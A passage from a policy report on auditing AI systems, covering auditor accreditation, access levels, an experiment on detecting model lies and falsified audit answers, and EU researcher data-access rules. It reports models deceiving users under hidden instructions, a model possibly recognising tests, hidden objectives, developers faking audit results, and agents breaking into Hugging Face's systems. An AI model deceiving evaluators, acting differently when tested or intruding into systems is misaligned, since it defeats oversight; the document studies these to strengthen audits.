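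Accreditation should then cover a defined kind of work. Kalkar and colleagues say, for example, that an organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms should not automatically be allowed to assess cyberattack capabilities. Under the Coalition for Health AI's existing rules, certified laboratories may put the coalition's mark only on reports of testing and calibration within the scope of their accreditation (Hill, 2025, *CHAI Assurance Resource Certification Manual*). The statisticians' firm might qualify only for statistical tests of hiring tools.

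Accreditation also has to expire. One of the main certificates for privacy professionals lasts two years, and AI methods may go out of date sooner. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would let the state revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Obsolescence is a useful ground because an auditor can keep following its approved protocol for years after the protocol has stopped detecting problems.

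### Certifying a management system

The most developed international admission rules are for bodies that certify AI management systems, a narrower job than auditing algorithms. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and risk procedures a company uses to govern its AI. Private certification bodies certify these systems against a standard called ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets requirements for the certification bodies, adding to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, can check that a certifier meets both.

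ISO/IEC 42006 covers the certifier's conflicts of interest, liability, use of outside experts and handling of confidential documents. The certifier's staff need general technical competence and specific competence in AI, which BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links to the newness of the market. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI presents special challenges. After issuing a certificate, the certifier must keep the company under surveillance, recertify it periodically, and suspend, withdraw or narrow the certificate when necessary. The general standard requires surveillance at least once a year and sets a three-year certification cycle.

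Two annexes on calculating audit time fill 14 of the ISO/IEC standard's roughly 30 pages. That emphasis is sensible, since a certifier that competes on price will be tempted to cut hours.

The certificate describes an organisation and does not show that any particular system works well or treats people fairly. A vendor could have a written policy on bias, a manager responsible for it and a schedule of reviews, and still sell a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.60. Good management should make this less likely, but the certifier does not have to calculate the ratio. By contrast, Kalkar and colleagues want each finding from independent verification to apply only to one version of one system in one setting, so that the developer could not extend it to its other products.

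### The PIP breast implants

A French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a large and experienced German certification company, had certified PIP's quality system. The German authorities had designated TÜV Rheinland for this work.

The EU's Court of Justice said in 2017 that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the visits. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then some 300,000 women in about 65 countries had received PIP implants.

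A German patient sued, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The court held that the rules at the time did not generally require a certifier to examine devices or records, or to visit unannounced, unless there was evidence that something might be wrong. But French appeal courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU law now requires certifiers to visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples.

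TÜV Rheinland would have qualified even under stricter entry requirements. The weakness was in the procedure, which let it rely on documents from a company that was lying. An AI auditor would repeat the mistake by reading a developer's test results without running the model, or by testing a version that differs from the one customers use. An accreditor should therefore review an applicant's methods as closely as its staff's qualifications, and refuse applicants whose methods do not include examining the product itself.

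### Differences between auditors at one firm

In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified it under a respected labour standard. The building had locked emergency exits and barred windows. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites this case and investigates why some auditors report more than others.

The researchers obtained records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked for child labour, unsafe conditions, underpayment and similar violations, and reported an average of 6.5 per audit. Because each factory had at least two audits, the researchers could compare different teams' reports on the same factory. They also allowed for the fact that later audits tend to find fewer violations, which could mean that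 the factory had fixed its problems.

| Difference between audit teams | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| One member has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member has taken one more course | About 2% more |
| The longest-serving member has five years at the firm instead of one | About 20% more |
| Women and men instead of men only | 7% more |
| Women only instead of men only | 6% more |

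The figure for experience follows from the study's estimate that the number of violations is proportional to

$$e^{0.07t - 0.004t^2}$$

where $t$ is the longest service of any team member, in years. The benefit of each extra year shrinks and disappears after about nine years, although rounding in the published numbers makes that point approximate. One possible reason is that experienced auditors find more but become choosier about what to write down.

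The other effects are modest. A returning auditor reports 0.3 fewer violations per audit, and an auditor reports one more for every seven additional courses. The study was not an experiment. The company assigned auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead, so serious bias is less likely but still possible. The engineers in Gujarat repeated inspections, but nobody did so in this study, so a higher count is only indirect evidence of a more accurate audit.

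Even so, the results can inform admission rules. All these auditors worked for the same firm, so accrediting the firm would have treated them as equals. Short and colleagues found that clients choose an auditing firm carefully and then mostly let it decide whom to send. An accreditor could set requirements for each team, such as minimum training and at least one experienced member.

The study also found no clear benefit from graduate degrees, although courses in auditing did help. Few teams included anyone with a graduate degree, so the study could have missed an effect. But an accreditor that requires degrees may be excluding people without getting better audits.

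The finding on familiarity concerns individual auditors rather than firms, so it need not conflict with the evidence from financial auditing that fraud is more common in the first years of an audit firm's work for a client. An auditing firm could stay with a client long enough to learn its systems while rotating the people it sends, as Short and colleagues recommend.

### Minimum conditions for evaluators

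The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI models, has published a standard called AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Their account of it and that of Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, together give these main conditions:

- The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
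- It has enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and enough time to do the job thoroughly.
- It decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results.
- Its payment does not depend on what it finds.
- It discloses possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
- The report identifies the evaluator and states the scope, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication.

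Kalkar and colleagues cite another rule from the same drafters, which would bar people from an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company.

Most of these conditions concern the fairness of the evaluation more than the competence of the evaluator. An incompetent team could meet nearly all of them if it had plenty of time, computing power and freedom, and a competent team could fail because the developer gave it only three days. AEF-1 is therefore a good basis for contracts and for judging finished reports, but an accreditor would still need its own test of evaluators' skill.

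### Large firms and small ones

Every entry requirement costs money to meet, and much of that cost is the same however many audits a firm does. Suppose accreditation costs $150,000 a year in staff time, insurance and fees. A firm that does 100 audits a year pays $1,500 per audit, and one that does five pays $30,000. An extra $30,000 might be affordable for a frontier audit, since Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even a basic one costs $300,000 to $600,000. But it could exceed the whole fee for a simple bias audit of a hiring tool.

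Liability also favors large accounting firms, which can survive a lawsuit more easily than a group of five statisticians can. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors usually have far less money than the developers they examine, and may refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of being sued.

Auditing can become concentrated in a few large firms even without strict entry rules. The EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors to be independent and expert but does not license them, and the biggest platforms still hired the biggest firms. EY audited Google and Meta in the first round, and KPMG audited TikTok. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hired a small specialist, Holistic AI. Companies may choose a large firm because it has enough staff or because investors trust its signature, and making it easier to become an auditor would not change either reason.

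Auditors are hard to discipline when there are few of them. After Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, only four global accounting firms were left to audit most large companies. In 2005 US prosecutors decided not to indict one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared reducing the number to three. A body that accredits AI auditors would face the same problem if only three or four were qualified, because it could not remove one without leaving developers unaudited.

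Loose rules, on the other hand, could admit auditors who do poor work. Nobody has measured how much entry standards affect the quality of AI audits, but the factory study suggests that untrained and inexperienced auditors miss problems. A job applicant or a small employer couldn't tell their clean reports from anyone else's, and a company with something to hide would have a reason to seek them out.

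### People outside the current pool

Kalkar and colleagues say the existing pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers and the evaluators those developers hire. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which they cite on the social circles that evaluators and developers share, warns of an ideological "monoculture". If both groups share a view of which risks matter, they may test carefully for bioweapons but neglect, say, how a chatbot treats people who write in a second language.

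An entry test could even make this worse if members of the existing pool design it, because they will plant the kinds of fault they already know how to look for. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators have opinions, but expect them not to let those opinions settle the result in advance. They say that measuring ideological conflicts of interest needs more research, so for now an accreditor would do better to recruit test designers from several professions than to screen applicants for their beliefs.

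The EU's consultation shows how easily insiders can end up writing the rules for auditors. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help develop independence and qualification requirements for outside evaluators of the most capable models. Everyone had nine days to apply, and applicants needed experience of high-quality evaluations or a record of influential writing on the subject, such as prominent white papers. Members of the Commission's network of evaluators who focused on the topic had only to mention their membership. These are reasonable ways to find experts quickly, but they favour people who are already well connected.

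Evaluators outside rich countries face a more basic obstacle. Adan and colleagues examined twelve evaluation projects concerning African languages, institutions or users. African researchers often supplied data, language skills and test questions, while outside institutions controlled the computing power, the funding or access to the models. Researchers who controlled a project's design but not these resources had at most partial independence. Adan and colleagues also cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources.

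Official cooperation follows a similar pattern. Kenya is the only African country among the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models itself in any of the network's three published exercises.

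Poverty does not fully explain this division of labour, since Adan and colleagues also list the EU's AI Office, which ran tests that others had designed, among those with only part of the control. The evidence covers only twelve projects, all with public documentation. But it shows a problem that admission rules could create. If an accreditor requires a record of testing frontier models, it will exclude people whom developers never allowed to test one, however skilled they are.

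### Ways to admit more auditors without lowering standards

Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation. A foundational certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could gain experience by doing limited jobs, such as technical analysis, on a larger team. A single small team could carry out the most basic audits, while audits offering more confidence would require accredited organisations. Clients may see the word "accredited" and overlook the tier, so every report should state the tier, much as the Coalition for Health AI restricts the use of its mark.

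Blind proficiency tests are probably the fairest remedy for small firms, because a correct answer counts the same whoever gives it. They could also replace the track-record requirement that keeps newcomers out. But someone has to pay to build realistic systems with known faults and to keep replacing them as the answers leak.

Few small firms could audit a frontier developer alone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. A consortium can fill these roles by combining, for example, an accounting firm, a security tester and a group of five statisticians. Kalkar et al. and Brundage et al. both want one lead organisation to answer for the whole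 audit.

A consortium can also bring in recent employees of AI developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving them narrow technical tasks as subcontractors if a long waiting period would shut out too many experts. A subcontractor could then do all the real work while the lead auditor only lends its name. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings may help, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures improved results in financial auditing. Specialists should also be allowed to lead audits in their own field, or the accounting firms will end up choosing which small firms survive.

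Training grants address the shortage of people more directly. Kalkar and colleagues would pay for them from the pooled fund and separate grant decisions from accreditation decisions, so that an accreditor doesn't judge firms it has paid to train. Brundage and colleagues see particular promise in training academic researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the income. Many may also hope to work for an AI developer, so they would need to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as everyone else. Grants for researchers in poorer countries would have to cover computing power that no developer or cloud provider can withdraw.

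Community groups can contribute knowledge that a technical exam does not measure. Kalkar and colleagues describe a proposal for accessibility testing in which people with disabilities join the test team and try AI tools in homes, workplaces and public spaces. A tenants' association could explain which documents its members struggle to provide, and this might help the auditors find a fault in a landlord's screening software. The association would not need full accreditation, because the auditors would still draw the conclusions.

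The African projects show how an association in such a role can end up working unpaid or without power on somebody else's audit. To prevent this, the contract could guarantee the association payment for its time, a say in which harms the auditors test for, and the right to publish its own comments beside the report.

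## How much access different audits need

Even a skilled and impartial auditor can judge only what the auditee lets it see. The minimum access under the evaluators' standard AEF-1 is open-ended queries to the model. That is ample for some audits and nearly useless for others.

### The ladder of access

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | What the company claims | Whether the claims are true |
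| Black-box queries | How the system responds to chosen inputs | Failures that nobody thought to test for |
| Output probabilities | How close the system came to a different answer | Why it came that close |
| Activations and weights | What information and abilities the model contains | How people use it |
| Training data | Where a fault may have come from | How the finished system behaves |
| Logs | What the system did in real use | What it would do in new situations |
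| Documents and staff interviews | Who decided what, and what they knew | Whether the system works as they describe |

Public information can be revealing. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that when X released the structure of its recommendation system, readers learned that about half of a user's feed came from accounts the user already followed. But without the trained weights, a system's structure does not show how it will rank a particular post.

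Black-box queries test the system itself, and a developer can make them more informative by supplying a version of the model without refusal training, switching off the filters around it, or showing its written reasoning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this helps evaluators distinguish a model that cannot do something dangerous from one that declines to do it.

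Output probabilities are the model's chances of producing each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of answering a question with a particular dangerous word. An auditor who can only sample answers would need to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing that word even once, while an auditor who can read the probabilities would see the 0.1% after asking once.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer. With these and the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also recommend fine-tuning, or training the model a little further. Fine-tuning can expose abilities that a model normally doesn't show. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training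 of language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples.

Training data can help auditors explain a fault but rarely proves that one exists, because developers can build very different models from the same data. But examining it can reveal problems that queries would probably miss. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found child-abuse content in widely used training datasets, where earlier users had overlooked it.

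Documents record design choices, such as the weights in a ranking formula. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". According to Cen and Alur, the company's data scientists found in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. An auditor with the formula could have asked about the weighting two years earlier, though only logs or tests would have shown its effect.

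A hiring tool's logs might show whether recruiters ever overrule a low score. Kalkar and colleagues warn that organisations using AI often do not collect such information, so an auditor may have to ask for logging to start months before the audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists forms of access for outsiders who work inside a developer, including access to staff, internal monitoring systems, agent logs and incident reports. Auditors need similar access to answer questions about how a developer uses its unreleased models, since there is no public product to query.

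The levels of access only partly form a ladder. An auditor who has a model's weights can also query it and read its probabilities, but access to training data, logs and documents is separate, and an auditor may get these without being able to run the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The researchers could study what the agents had done but not test whether the model would do it again.

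Labels for access also vary. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put basic fine-tuning in a "grey-box" category between black-box and white-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do.

### How many applicants a hiring audit needs

The invented hiring tool recommends 30% of one group and 24% of another, a gap of 6 percentage points. An auditor who tests it on a sample of applicants will measure a slightly different gap, by chance. With $n$ people in each group, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

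$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{n} + \frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{n}}$$

Each fraction under the root measures how much chance moves one group's rate. To estimate the gap to within 3 points, the auditor sets $m$ to 0.03 and solves for $n$:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times (0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.24 \times 0.76)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}675$$

The auditor needs about 1,675 people in each group and no access to the tool's internal workings. Because the formula squares the margin, narrowing it to 1 point would take nine times as many people, about 15,000 in each group.

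Even a sample of 1,675 may be too small to show whether the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule, because the 95% range for the impact ratio runs from about 0.72 to 0.90, which includes the 0.80 threshold.

Many employers do not have that many records for one job. The pymetrics data averaged about 2,400 applications per position, and most of those applicants had not stated their race. With black-box access, an auditor could add invented applicants, but the audit's result would depend on how realistic those applicants were.

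New York City's rules allow this kind of test data only if the real records are too few for a statistically significant audit. The rules also forbid auditors to infer a missing race or sex. Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not define statistical significance. Two careful auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same records are sufficient, and they might get different results if one used invented applicants and the other did not.

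### An experiment with access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues studied whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that took in whatever the auditor could see and produced an estimate or a verdict. They trained the probe on cases with known answers and tested it on new ones, repeating this 64 times for each of many combinations of access, data and computing power.

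The first level of access covered only the system's final output. The second added its scores or probabilities, and the third added its hidden layers, the stages of calculation inside the model. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts. Computing power meant the number of adjustable values in the probe, which is a much narrower measure than an audit firm's computing budget.

| Task | Systems audited | Data | What the probe had to do |
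|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions |
| Falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Tell whether the developer had reported the model's real answer |
| Lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Tell whether a reply was a lie |

For fairness, Goyal and colleagues measured the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average distance between an estimate and the true value. If the true gap is 6 percentage points and two estimates are 4 and 9, the errors are 2 and 3 points and the MAE is 2.5 points, or 0.025.

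The score for the two detection tasks was AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A coin toss scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.00.

| Task | Gain from access | Gain from data | Gain from computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (fall in MAE) | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | 0.02 to 0.10 |
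| Falsified answers (rise in AUROC) | About 0.19 on average | Little after about 100 queries | Little beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies (rise in AUROC) | 0.13 from the first hidden layer seen, 0.01 or less from each later one | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 |

The fairness result is what one would expect from the sample-size calculation. Auditors can calculate a gap between two averages from outputs, so those who already have outputs mainly need more of them.

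For detecting lies, by contrast, access to one hidden layer helped the probe slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts did. The researchers used transcripts in which a hidden instruction had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple statements, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98.

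The value of access also depended on the model. With 3,000 transcripts, a small probe that read only the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. A regulator that based its access rules on tests of Gemma would give auditors of Mistral's model too little access.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, their AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. In one new test, a model lied on multiple-choice questions about weapons or hacking by choosing a different answer from the one it normally gave. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on these lies, about the same as guessing. On average, more training data made the probes that used hidden layers slightly worse on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise when a model had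 been told to lie, rather than when it was lying.

Even a detector that scores 0.99 can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 95% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If 1% of 10,000 replies were lies, it would flag 95 lies and 495 honest replies, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct. Lies were much more common in the training transcripts, where they made up about half of the replies.

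The experiment has other limits. The fairness and falsification tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, trained on synthetic data. The lie-detection task used real language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, but all four had openly available weights, and the transcripts came from a benchmark. Real auditors would seldom have a thousand practice models with known answers. Better methods might get more out of the same resources, though, so the scores are a lower bound on what auditors could achieve. The exact figures should not go into a regulation, but the contrast between the tasks is probably more durable because it has an obvious explanation.

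### Falsified answers

An auditing body has to plan for auditees that cheat. In the falsification task, the auditor sent a query, and a dishonest developer reported the model's answer to a different input. To make the cheating hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose a substitute input that produced the opposite prediction with similar confidence and otherwise resembled the original query as closely as possible.

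When the probe had only the model's predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had, because a false "reject" looks exactly like a true one. On average, access to the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps more information about which input the developer really used.

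When the researchers tried a cruder cheat, choosing substitutes without matching the model's confidence, the raw score was enough to detect it almost perfectly. The access an auditor needs therefore depends on how skilfully the auditee cheats, which the auditor cannot know in advance.

The simulated developer also falsified only the answer, and handed over the real hidden layers for the substitute input. A developer willing to fake an answer might fake the layers too, although making several layers consistent with one another is harder.

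This result weakens one argument for black-box audits. Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that recruiters can misreport their preferences to an auditor, whereas an AI system's responses to queries are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. The guarantee holds only if the queries reach the system that people actually use and the responses come back unaltered.

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, without access to the software.

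An auditor of a chatbot can send some of the test queries through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers. An auditor of a hiring tool could check the vendor's answers against recommendations in the employers' own logs. Neither check works for a model that nobody outside the company uses yet, so audits before release need internal access more.

A model may also behave differently under test even if its developer is honest. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research raised this concern about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but it may have recognised that it was being tested.

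### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. A system has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor can find failures by querying it but cannot prove that there are none. The auditor also cannot test the model separately from the filters around it, or rule out that the developer has tuned it to pass known tests.

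They think internal access could provide evidence of safety as well as danger. Their example is a model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. If a user mentions being conservative or liberal, and a classifier reading the model's activations cannot predict which, that is better evidence that the model will not pander this way than any number of sample conversations.

The lie-detection results suggest caution about this. The probes for Llama and Mistral found almost no signal in the multiple-choice lies, although the models were lying. Casper and colleagues' classifier would have the advantage of training on the exact feature in question. But a probe may find nothing because it is a poor probe, so an auditor should first show that the probe can detect the problem in a model known to have it.

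Cen and Alur see more merit in black-box access and would make it the legal minimum. It reveals few trade secrets, costs less than deeper access, and can be used before a system is released. Auditors can also use one standard test on many systems, even after developers change the design. But Cen and Alur agree that queries cannot reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and intent often matters under US law.

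The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur say black-box access is not always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues say queries are useful. They differ mainly about how much access auditors should get by default. Cen and Alur doubt that auditors need the whole development process in most cases, since an audit that suits many systems cannot be tailored to the details of each. Casper and colleagues fear that today's voluntary black-box audits will become the legal norm, and that weak audits will make people trust systems they shouldn't. They point out that Google, lobbying the EU in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

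Goyal and colleagues' results support Cen and Alur on fairness and Casper and colleagues on falsified answers. Goyal and colleagues also mention an earlier "auditing game", in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. This is weak evidence for Casper and colleagues' position because it compares so few teams. Sarah Cen co-wrote both the paper arguing for black-box access as a minimum and the paper reporting the later experiment, which makes the experiment's finding against relying on predictions alone somewhat more persuasive.

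### Matching access to the question

An auditing body should decide what it wants to know first, and then ask for the access that could answer it. For a hiring tool, that might look like this:

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does the tool recommend two groups at different rates for the same job? | Queries or past results, for enough people |
| Does the auditor see the same tool that employers use? | Employers' logs, or queries that the vendor cannot recognise |
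| Why is there a gap? | Training data and design documents |
| Did the vendor know about it? | Internal test results and staff interviews |

Without this rule, auditors can ask for too much access as well as too little. A vendor can reasonably object if an auditor demands the model's weights just to calculate an impact ratio, and anything extra the vendor hands over could leak.

Brundage and colleagues would also make access proportional to how much confidence the audit is meant to give, which they grade in "AI Assurance Levels". This is useful because a claim such as "the vendor did not deceive us" needs much more evidence than "we found no gap in the data we received".

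The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information a significant jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information a step change. These levels would give companies and evaluators a common vocabulary, but each one ties the type of access to the amount of information and the change in capability. A fairness audit of a very capable model might need only black-box access and many queries, while an audit of a much less capable model might need internal access if its developer could be falsifying answers.

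What an auditor can do with any level of access depends on how much time it has. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. They say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. White-box access for five days may therefore be less useful than black-box access for a month. During a long evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluators never tested.

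To settle disputes over what evidence an audit question requires, Kalkar and colleagues propose that the auditor write a plan before testing begins. The plan would state the question, the version of the system, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed. The body that licenses auditors would check that each request is proportionate. A company could object and offer an alternative, and an independent arbitrator would make the final decision. If the company still did not provide the evidence, the auditor could report having too little to reach a conclusion. Companies would then gain less by withholding evidence, because doing so could not get them a clean report.

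If the question determines how much access an auditor gets, a company can limit access by limiting the questions. The Hugging Face investigators had only the seven questions that they had agreed in advance. The auditor should therefore choose the questions and be able to add more when early results look suspicious. Kalkar and colleagues would allow this as long as the auditor records the reasons and reports exploratory findings separately from the planned tests. Separate reporting matters because an auditor who keeps testing will eventually find some disparity by chance.

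## Legal rights of access for outside researchers

Under the procedure that Kalkar and colleagues propose, an auditor with an official mandate could take a dispute over evidence to an arbitrator. University researchers and campaign groups have no such mandate. They have mostly seen only what companies chose to show them, and companies have repeatedly reversed those decisions.

### Access that depends on goodwill

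In 2020 researchers at New York University started the Ad Observatory to study political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and its explanations of why they were seeing them. The researchers could look for political ads that Facebook had failed to label. Facebook demanded that they stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from its archive of political ads. Facebook cited a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied publicly that the settlement allowed for good-faith research.

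Facebook had some reason to worry about researchers' tools, since the data that reached Cambridge Analytica came from a quiz app an academic had built. But that app gathered data about its users' friends, who had not consented. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reviewed the Ad Observatory's code and found that it respected people's privacy.

Other withdrawals affected far more people. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free research access to its API (an interface through which software can download posts in bulk), and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). CrowdTangle showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, and journalists used it to report which sources were most popular. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to academics and non-profit researchers who apply, so most commercial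 newsrooms lost access less than three months before a US presidential election.

A company can also cooperate generously and still keep control. For a study of the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics design experiments on the feeds of consenting users. In one, replacing Facebook's ranking algorithm with a chronological feed for three months did not measurably change people's political attitudes. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over their papers. But Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics could ask only for what they knew existed. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe it, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

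In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation. The "normal" feed in the experiment therefore contained less misinformation than usual for part of the study, and the result may not apply to Facebook at other times. Better access might have exposed this problem sooner.

Evaluators of frontier AI are in a similar position. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators privileges like those of employees, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over publishing the findings.

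### The two routes in Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data that they would otherwise need a company's permission to use. The right applies only to research on the very large platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates, and there are separate access rules for public and non-public data.

| | Public data | Non-public data |
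|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Examples | Posts, comments and view counts that anyone can see | Which posts each user saw, results of product tests, moderation records |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Which non-profits can apply | Any that are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data | Only those that count as research organisations |

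To get non-public data under the Digital Services Act, each applicant must belong to a research organisation. The act takes this term from EU copyright law, which defines it as a university, institute or other body whose primary goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. The body must either be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. The act's preamble adds that civil society groups may qualify if they do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. A non-profit research institute therefore has a strong claim, and a campaign group with its own research team could argue that it qualifies. A tenants' association that does no research could help a university frame its questions, but its staff could not see the data.

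Researchers outside the EU can use both routes, provided they study risks within it.

### How a request for non-public data works

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a "delegated act", sets out the details of the procedure that the main law left open.

Researchers apply through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Digital Services Act. They can choose the coordinator in their own country or the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, but only the latter decides. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, explain how they will protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or children's health, or the platform's measures against them.

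**Necessity and proportionality.** The coordinator then asks whether the research needs the data and whether the request is excessive. Suppose a team wants to know whether a video app recommends posts about self-harm to teenagers. Three months of viewing records from a sample of teenage accounts might pass this test. Five years of records from every account would probably fail, because most of those records could not help answer the question.

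Outsiders do not know what a platform records. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on coordinated propaganda, warns that researchers may not know enough to specify their request precisely. The delegated act tries to solve this by making platforms publish catalogues of their data. Applicants can also ask for data missing from the catalogue. This matters because the catalogues are still superficial, according to a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

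**The platform's objection.** If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets a date for access. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, such as different data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. Under the delegated act, commercial sensitivity is a reason to change how researchers get the data, for instance by adding security measures, but not an automatic reason to refuse.

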